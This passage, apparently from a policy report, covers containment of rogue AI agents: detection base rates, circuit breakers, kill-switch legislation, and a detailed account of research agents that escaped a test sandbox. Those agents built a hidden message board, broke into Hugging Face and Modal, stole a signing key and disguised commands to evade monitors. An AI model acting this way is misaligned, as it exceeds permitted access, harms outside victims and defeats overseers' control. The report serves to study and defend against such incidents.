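The same flag therefore deserves far more weight during an outbreak than on an ordinary day. But responders may not know whether an outbreak is under way, because they learn how common unsanctioned agents are mainly by finding them.

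The calculation also assumes that the follow-up check's errors are independent of the detector's. If both look for signs of a newly installed model, a lawful installation that triggers the detector will also trigger the check. If only 1 percent of the false flags have a cause that also triggers the check, about 110 wrongly flagged agents remain instead of 10, and the chance that a confirmed flag is right drops from 47 percent to about 7.5 percent. If the check only repeated the detector's test, it would confirm all 10,000 false alarms.

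Asking the account's owner about the installation is a better check, but an agent that had taken over the owner's email could reply as the owner, so the question should go through another channel.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Whether a 47 percent chance is enough depends on what the responders intend to do. Let p be the probability that the target is unsanctioned, B the harm averted by stopping a real one, and C the cost of stopping an innocent one. Leaving the target alone has an expected cost of pB, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when

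pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

The mildest measure is pausing one session. If a pause costs an innocent user $10 and stopping a real target averts $100,000 of harm, a pause is justified when the chance that the agent is a real target exceeds about 0.01 percent. An agent with a single unconfirmed flag has a 0.1 percent chance, ten times that threshold. Nearly all of the 10,000 or so flagged agents would be paused by mistake, but pausing them all would cost about $100,000 and avert about $990,000 of harm.

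Suppose responders are considering cutting off a cloud region, a group of data centres that serves many customers. The cut would cost $200 million and, if the target is real, avert $300 million of harm. The formula gives a threshold of 40 percent, so a 47 percent probability that the target is real seems to be enough to act.

But the formula counts C only when the target is innocent. Cutting off a region harms its other customers even when the target is guilty. Microsoft's 2014 seizure of domains belonging to the company No-IP similarly cut off lawful users along with criminals. When the harm occurs either way, responders should act only if pB > C, which means p > C / B. The threshold is then 67 percent, and they should keep looking for evidence or find a narrower measure. If B is smaller than C, they should not cut off the region even if they are certain the target is guilty.

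The rule can give absurd results when the estimate of B is very large. If the harm at stake is $1 trillion, the threshold for cutting off the region falls to 0.02 percent, and one unconfirmed flag would be enough. With 10,000 false flags, hardly any region would stay connected. The mistake is to count the whole $1 trillion as the benefit of cutting off the region. Responders should count only the harm that milder measures would leave. If pausing the flagged agent would avert 99 percent of the harm, cutting off the region would avert only the last $10 billion, and its threshold would rise to 2 percent.

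### What a day of checking costs

Gathering better evidence takes time, and the copies may be multiplying in the meantime. If they double every six hours, a day of verification allows 12 copies to become 192, a 16-fold increase. At that rate of growth, a team able to remove 500 copies a day cannot remove them as fast as they multiply once there are more than about 180, so a one-day delay could leave the team unable to contain an outbreak it could have contained earlier.

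Quarantine avoids much of this problem when responders control the machine. They can pause the agent first and verify afterwards, so a false alarm causes a delay instead of lost work. They cannot do this to copies they have not located, or on machines whose owners refuse to cooperate. In those cases, they must choose between acting on weak evidence and allowing further growth.

### Circuit breakers and escalatory measures

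People are too slow to make some decisions, so Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of containment. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. An escalatory measure is a stop that people with authority order deliberately and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

He proposes circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as a feedback loop among many agents that trade or allocate resources faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the loop, and people can then investigate and restart them. He proposes escalatory measures for adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the responders and could resume once they stop intervening. These measures form a ladder of increasingly severe steps, an idea he borrows from Cold War nuclear strategy, and each higher step needs approval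 from a higher authority.

Both kinds of measure come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure the incident justifies disrupting:

| Class | Disruption | Circuit breakers | Escalatory measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the agent |
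| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure such as cloud regions and networks | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinated international action |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production |

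Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally a bad fit for Class 2, because a false alarm could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He makes an exception for a breaker with an extreme threshold, for a situation in which people could no longer carry out the measures themselves. Otherwise, he thinks Class 2 needs the highest political authority and very high confidence, which he admits may not come quickly.

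His proposed threshold is that a class of measures becomes justified when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would do. This is a sensible guard against overreaction, but it is too slow for a growing threat. If cumulative damage doubles every six hours, the next day adds 15 times the damage done so far. Suppose responders took a measure when the damage was only a fifteenth of what the measure itself would do. If it worked at once, within a day it would prevent as much damage as it caused. Responders also cannot prevent damage already done, so the decision should depend on the damage they can still prevent, weighted by the probability that they have identified the threat correctly.

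A harder problem is that responders may not know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, which Gruetzemacher lists among the questions his framework leaves open. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for controlling markets in which AI agents trade with one another, suggests a response that could begin before anyone knows the cause. Sudden jumps in transactions, one group of agents monopolising a resource, or unusually rapid creation of new tools would trigger an automatic circuit breaker. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Every halt would lead to an analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The automatic stop would give responders time to decide what to do. However,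 the proposal sets no numerical thresholds for the triggers, and a stop could still be a false alarm.

Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system it protects. An attacker could then no longer keep the system running by disabling the breaker, but could shut the system down by damaging the breaker. That may be acceptable for a data centre that trains models, but it would be a bad trade-off for a hospital.

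### What happened with stock-market halts

Gruetzemacher's first example of a circuit breaker is the automatic halt that stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide rules in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have since had to both raise and lower the size of the price drop that triggers a halt.

Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* counts only one market-wide halt before 2020, on 27 October 1997. At the time, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes if the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 350 points, and for an hour if it fell 550. Because share prices had risen, a 350-point drop was only about 4 percent by early 1998. That year, regulators approved much wider triggers, equivalent to about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers'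 for Stock Trading* reports concern that the old triggers cut off trading too quickly and might set off panic selling.

The wider triggers then led to a miss on 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within an afternoon without falling far enough to cause a halt. The consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) by the stock exchange IEX. In 2012 the exchanges narrowed the triggers again, to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500, a broader index. Falls of 7 or 13 percent stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they come late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day.

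A trigger for AI agents could go out of date in the same way as the 350-point rule. If it were set at a fixed number of agents or amount of computing power, ordinary growth would make it easier to set off over time. The rules for individual shares also include a short check before trading stops. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US guide for investors, explains that trading in a share pauses for five minutes only if the price reaches the edge of its permitted range and stays there for 15 seconds.

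The 7 percent trigger stopped the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, including one second after the opening on 16 March. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges, their regulatory body and trading firms, concluded in its 2021 report that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. But the index ended three of the four days below the level that had triggered the halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but that investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

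Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a trading halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that price falls in March 2020 appeared to accelerate towards the threshold for a halt. However, the World Federation of Exchanges used detailed records of trades and quotes and found that traders held back just before the halts. Those records are better evidence than prices alone, but the federation is a trade body whose members operate the circuit breakers.

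China's experience was much worse. From the start of January 2016, its market-wide breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent and closed the market early if it fell 7 percent. The market hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it had begun. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Chinese share prices had often moved by 5 percent in a day during the previous year, so a fairly ordinary day's trading could set off the first trigger. The second trigger was so close to the first that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

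The comparison between stock market circuit breakers and AI containment is weaker than it looks. Everyone can see that an index has fallen 7 percent, so exchanges know the event is real and can be wrong only about whether a halt will help. A circuit breaker for agents would have to rely on the uncertain signals described above, and an adversarial agent that learned the threshold could keep its activity just below it.

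### The CrowdStrike outage

An automatic security system can also cause more damage than the threat it guards against. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack and receives frequent updates on what to look for. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

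The software crashed while reading the update rather than mistaking healthy machines for infected ones, so this was not strictly a false alarm. But the outcome resembled a false alarm across a whole network, and it exposes a weakness in the base-rate calculation. An average error rate of 0.1 percent could mean either 10,000 mistaken stops every day among 10 million agents, or no mistakes for 999 days followed by a day on which a faulty rule stopped all 10 million. The second pattern does far more harm, because a hospital may be able to manage without one agent but not without all of them.

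Restarting the machines also took far longer than stopping them. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took some organisations days. A breaker for AI agents should therefore need a person's approval to stop more than a set number of systems, and there should be a way to restart them that does not depend on the software that stopped them. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. Staging protects against a faulty rule, but it also loses some of the speed that makes an automatic stop useful against agents that double every few hours.

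### Whether circuit breakers are politically cheap

Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could introduce circuit breakers now with relatively little political difficulty, because markets, nuclear plants and electricity grids already have them. He says escalatory measures would need authorisation at the level of national security.

The claim is convincing for Class 0, because a developer can install an automatic stop on its own machines without asking anyone, and most of the disruption from a false alarm falls on the developer itself. It becomes doubtful at Class 1, where his examples include powers for regulators to shut down AI systems across whole sectors and to split up national networks. Such powers need legislation, and the people who lose service will often have no connection with the incident. The market precedents don't show that this is easy either, since US exchanges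 adopted their circuit breakers only after a crash, and China's regulator had to withdraw its own within days of the first false alarms.

The nearest political test so far is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that would make large AI companies keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The test is imperfect because the orders would be deliberate, not automatic. Even the requirement to have a working switch drew objections within days. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop an intrusion at once. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

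The first objection is strong against a government order that arrives after the damage, but weaker against a switch that the company can use itself, which the bill would also require. The worry about minimum standards applies to most safety rules, and it matters less where companies would otherwise have no tested shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face cannot have been the original reason for the bill, although Reason describes concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to it. The bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

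The bill has sponsors from both parties, but it was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Four months in committee is normal and proves little about the opposition, but it does suggest that a proposal for a national shutdown capability still has to compete for time on the legislative agenda.

### Still no agreed trigger for an emergency response

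In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' safety frameworks. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers set escalation procedures and practise them.

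Several laws and proposals now contain thresholds, but none of them fills this gap:

| Source | Threshold | What it would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In most cases, confirmed harm; its catastrophic level is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A report to the authorities |
| EU AI Act | In most cases, confirmed serious harm | A report to the authorities |
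| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss-of-control scenario without any harm | A report, and possibly an order to slow or stop the system |
| Gomez and colleagues (proposal) | Theft or escape of a model's weights, loss of developer control, or help with weapons of mass destruction | International escalation |

The two laws mostly require harm to have happened, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under SB 53, even a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer whose weights have left its servers could therefore wait for evidence of such harm and never receive it.

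Gomez and colleagues would instead escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox. When they tried their criteria on ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no international response. Their loss-of-control case, about a strategically misaligned autonomous agent, led only to an alert. The criteria cover when to bring in other countries, but not what those countries should switch off.

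*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, would define both loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights as critical safety incidents. Because these measures are national, an agent that spreads across borders would be subject to different triggers for action in each country.

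The Kill Switch Act comes closest to setting a threshold for emergency action. It defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, covering any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, but it requires orders to be proportionate, so a minor case might justify only a slowdown. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an evaluation, would therefore not necessarily have activated the law. The same doubt applies to the break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Copies that doubled every six hours could double 60 times in that period, although any real outbreak would run out of suitable machines long before then.

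The bill requires the secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order, but it does not state how sure the secretary must be. A 47 percent chance might be enough to slow a system down, or the secretary might have to wait for near certainty while the copies multiply.

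## Stopping agents on the developer's own computers

Stopping misbehaving agents should be easier for a developer that runs them on its own machines than for any other responder, but it can still take days. After OpenAI began stopping the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it took ten days to find and shut down the last known version of the model mainly responsible.

### The steps of a shutdown

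An agent's parts usually sit on different machines. The model runs on servers with specialised processors, while its commands run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Ending a session means that the model issues no more commands, but a program it has already started can keep running. A complete shutdown therefore takes several steps:

1. Stop the sessions and freeze the sandboxes attached to them.
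2. Revoke keys and credentials. A stolen password still works after the session that stole it has ended, and another agent can use it.
3. Cut outgoing network access, so that any agent or program that responders have missed cannot reach other people's systems.
4. Freeze scheduled jobs. Training and testing systems start new agents automatically, often in large batches.
5. Preserve the logs, along with copies of the affected machines, before anyone wipes them.
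6. Search outside systems for accounts, files and programs that the agents left there.

The best order of steps depends on the incident. If agents are attacking someone, cutting off network access first makes sense, because one rule can block thousands of agents while staff are still working out which sessions to end. Responders who rebuild machines too early may destroy the only record of which credentials the agents held.

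Many systems issue temporary passes signed with a secret key. If an agent has stolen that key, revoking credentials can also fail, because the agent can make new passes as fast as responders cancel the old ones. Responders then have to replace the key.

### Why there is no single switch

A large developer runs the same model for training, testing, its own staff and paying customers, often on separate groups of machines with separate controls. Ending every test therefore leaves training and customer services running. The developer also keeps many checkpoints, which are versions of the weights saved at different stages of training, and builds other models from them, so a command that names only one checkpoint leaves the other versions and models running.

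In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI names two models whose agents took part. The main one was a research model that only a small number of staff used, so OpenAI could shut it down entirely. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so switching off every instance would have cut off customers. The agents in the attack were running in tests with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI stopped those tests instead. It says the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

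That solution depended on the misbehaviour being confined to a recognisable kind of work. If customers' agents had joined in, OpenAI would have had to identify the sessions involved or suspend the service for everyone.

Within a test, stopping every agent is usually easier than stopping suspects one by one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Identifying those 1,200 would have meant searching enormous records, whereas stopping the whole test would have required only its name. The other agents would have lost their work, but that loss matters little in a test.

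### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted internally, and they turned it into a message board and a route to the internet. Ninety-three percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

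The table follows OpenAI's timeline, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team sees both the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
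| 4–7 July | Artifactory fails; OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | Agents break into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
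| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI discovered its part in the first break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it happened, and 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access in May.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the attack's scale. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many joined from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI had ended the existing sessions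 on 9 July without freezing the scheduled runs, those later agents would still have started.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. But the damage was limited. According to an account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

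### The clean-up that failed

OpenAI could have stopped this on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and could see agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but unusual network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills.

OpenAI responded much more forcefully on 5 July. Staff took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator access. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

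The clean-up had repaired the service but had not changed the agents. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and its later analysis found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Restarting similar agents on the same impossible tasks gave them the same reason to look for another way out. The people leading the response also did not know how significant the message board was, though another team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

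### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, unlike the victims of the others disclosed in 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, which connected several signals that might have looked minor separately. The attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the timing had slowed its response.

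Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, but it could not stop the agents themselves because it did not know whose they were. When its investigators submitted the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

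OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The evidence Hugging Face had gathered turned out to include the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but neither company made the connection until 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored elsewhere.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. METR found that many agents in two separate batches had stopped early on 12 July, and it does not know why. OpenAI's shutdown ended a later intrusion into its own systems, not the attack.

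### What OpenAI shut off, and in what order

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, took control of a machine and created an administrator account. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute had shut down its own suspicious test within an hour.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
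|---|---|
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs |
| Early 20 July | Six groups of programs that agents had started, 311 storage areas used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts |
| Later on 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, outgoing network access from research sandboxes, and their access to Artifactory |
| By 23 July | Reported work on the research model's whole family; OpenAI also locked the weights |
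| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and the models built from it |
| 29 July | Another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic |

OpenAI restricted network access after the first sessions had stopped, when it already had evidence of an outside victim. Cutting the network at the first alert would have been safer, but it would have interrupted much unrelated research. The last two entries show how hard it is to confirm a shutdown. OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, yet a checkpoint could still be run six days later. The company then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them.

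METR did not examine the response, so this sequence rests on OpenAI's own account. METR's ability to check the agents' actions was also limited. Its three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

METR found that agents had disguised one command as another in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for preserving evidence. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a separate record. In either case, a developer should record an agent's commands somewhere the agent does not have write access.

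### What the agents left behind

| Place | What remained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Artifactory | Material for recovering a stolen signing key, and code for forging credentials |
| OpenAI's cloud | Programs with high privileges, and public entry points that may have exposed internal systems |
| Hugging Face | A control program that fetched new commands every five seconds, and private data copied into public datasets |
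| A storage service that OpenAI does not name | Stolen credentials and attack files, in a user's account |
| Modal | A customer's application connected to Hugging Face's private network |

The theft of the signing key did the most damage. Agents stole the key on 13 July and left it in a part of Artifactory that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model, in a separate test, found it and used it to regain administrator control. They could have continued the intrusion even if the agents that stole the key had been shut down.

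OpenAI could clean its own systems but needed other organisations' help with the rest. It arranged to preserve the files on the storage service before removing them, and those files then revealed the link with Hugging Face. Deleting them immediately would have removed a danger but might have delayed the discovery.

### Alerts and the 30-minute rule

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system that replaced this one. Small detectors first check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised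 access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

This reverses the usual burden of proof. On 27 June, staff had a real alert but decided it was not serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done. On 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both outcomes depend on the system rating the alert as severe.

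An hour from detection to pause is fast compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face, but it may be too slow for an agent that has already reached a set of weights, since each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes.

OpenAI plans to automate some of these decisions. It is building tools that can halt every test of a given kind across the company, and a system that ends a test if the people it pages do not answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states the goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would be a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense.

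According to the same post, OpenAI's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and about nine days before the alert that led to the shutdown. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied, after using what it learned to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. They could perform much worse on an unfamiliar incident.

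The monitors also rely heavily on written reasoning, which only partly shows what a model is doing. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The detectors that read internal activity offer some protection if models learn to do so anyway.

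### The pauses in August and September

After the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could resume. The pause also interrupted safety and alignment research, and OpenAI gave that research priority in moving to the new, more secure systems.

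On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a further two-week pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. The reasons were the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI had taken a similar step on a smaller scale with an internal model that disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. After staff saw the model behave in unwanted ways during long tasks, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. That pause was easier because few people were using the model.

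The August measures did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The company says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out more difficult routes.

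The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has barred internet access during this training. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The 11-day pause was clearly long enough to find serious flaws, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI found most of them, since it ran the tests and decided when to restart.

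Anthropic's pauses were narrower. Soon after OpenAI's August announcement, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures fit the incidents it had found, which all occurred in exercises set up by an outside company. Stopping those exercises removes the known danger with little disruption to other work, but gives less protection if the same behaviour appears in a setting that nobody has classed as high-risk.

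### Why a shutdown may come too late or fail

Shutting down a commercial model would affect people who had nothing to do with the incident. Customers build products on these models, and some may have no substitute ready. A developer can reduce the harm by suspending only the dangerous functions, such as running code or browsing the web, and letting the model keep answering questions. It could also move customers to an older model. Both options need preparation, and neither helps customers whose work depends on agents with full access to tools.

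Staff may also hesitate to stop a run because doing so is expensive. Pausing can be worthwhile even if most alerts are false, but staff who repeatedly interrupt their colleagues' work over false alerts would be under pressure to declare the next one false. OpenAI's rule calls for a conclusive finding within 30 minutes. That helps only if someone without a stake in the run decides what counts as conclusive.

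Automatic shutdown removes the hesitation but makes the monitoring system more important. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company under competitive pressure could save money by exempting work that seems safe, and the monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the July attack.

The agents can also attack the controls. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. There is no sign that they used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but agents that wanted to avoid shutdown would have had good reason to try. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has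 fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

A tool that can halt every test across a company is an especially attractive target, because an agent that disabled it could keep running and an intruder who took it over could stop the company's research. The tool needs its own machines and credentials, outside any network the agents can reach. Regular drills should include old checkpoints and rarely used systems, because a shutdown that works on the main model may miss a low-traffic checkpoint like the one OpenAI found on 29 July.

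## Cutting off copies elsewhere: computing power, accounts, money and networks

When a copy runs on hardware outside the developer's control, responders may not know where the machine is, and its owner may refuse to help. Responders can still put pressure on the copy's suppliers. Some of these are chokepoints, which are services or suppliers that many agents depend on and few organisations control, such as a large cloud company or a payment network. How well a chokepoint works depends largely on the model's size, because large models can run in far fewer places than small ones.

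### How much hardware a copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model needs enough memory to hold its weights. Each number in the weights is a parameter, and the space they take up is

gigabytes = (parameters in billions × bits per parameter) / 8.

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. Many accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 14 of them. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so this model needs two servers. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

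Compression changes these figures. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes the model smaller, at some cost in accuracy.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB, 27 accelerators | 1,050 GB, 14 accelerators | 525 GB, 7 accelerators |
| 122 billion | 244 GB, 4 accelerators | 122 GB, 2 accelerators | 61 GB, 1 accelerator |
| 8 billion | 16 GB, 1 accelerator | 8 GB, a laptop | 4 GB, a laptop |

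These figures are minimums, because an agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. At 4 bits, the largest model fits in a single server. Some recent accelerators have 288 gigabytes each, and two of them could hold it.

A model can also run on several machines, each holding some of its layers. For every token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, the machines pass intermediate results from one to the next. If those results take up 32 kilobytes, a one-gigabyte-per-second link can handle about 30,000 tokens a second, so ordinary data-centre connections are fast enough. Home connections are much worse. At 4 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would need at least 22 home computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards. If each transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, an agent would produce less than one token a second.

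A running copy of a very large model is therefore almost certainly in a data centre, or at least in a building with expensive servers. A small one could be on any of hundreds of millions of personal computers. Small models are usually less capable, but responders can't count on that. In Palisade's tests, the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced working replicas more often than the one with 122 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Dormant copies need only storage, not accelerators, and even a 1.05-terabyte copy fits on one disk.

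### Cloud providers and customer checks

A cloud provider controls its machines, so it can suspend a server within minutes of deciding to. If it saves the contents of memory and disk first, the suspension is a reversible quarantine. Identifying which server to suspend is hard, because a model copy that rents one looks like any other small customer.

"Know your customer" rules, which require customer checks like those that banks make, could help. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes a 2024 US proposal to require such checks from cloud companies and their foreign resellers. In a crisis, the records would give responders someone to call about a suspicious server, and an agent without identity documents would have more trouble opening an account. But the agent could use a stolen identity, pay a person to open the account, or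 break into a server rented by a legitimate customer, whose good record would make the server look less suspicious.

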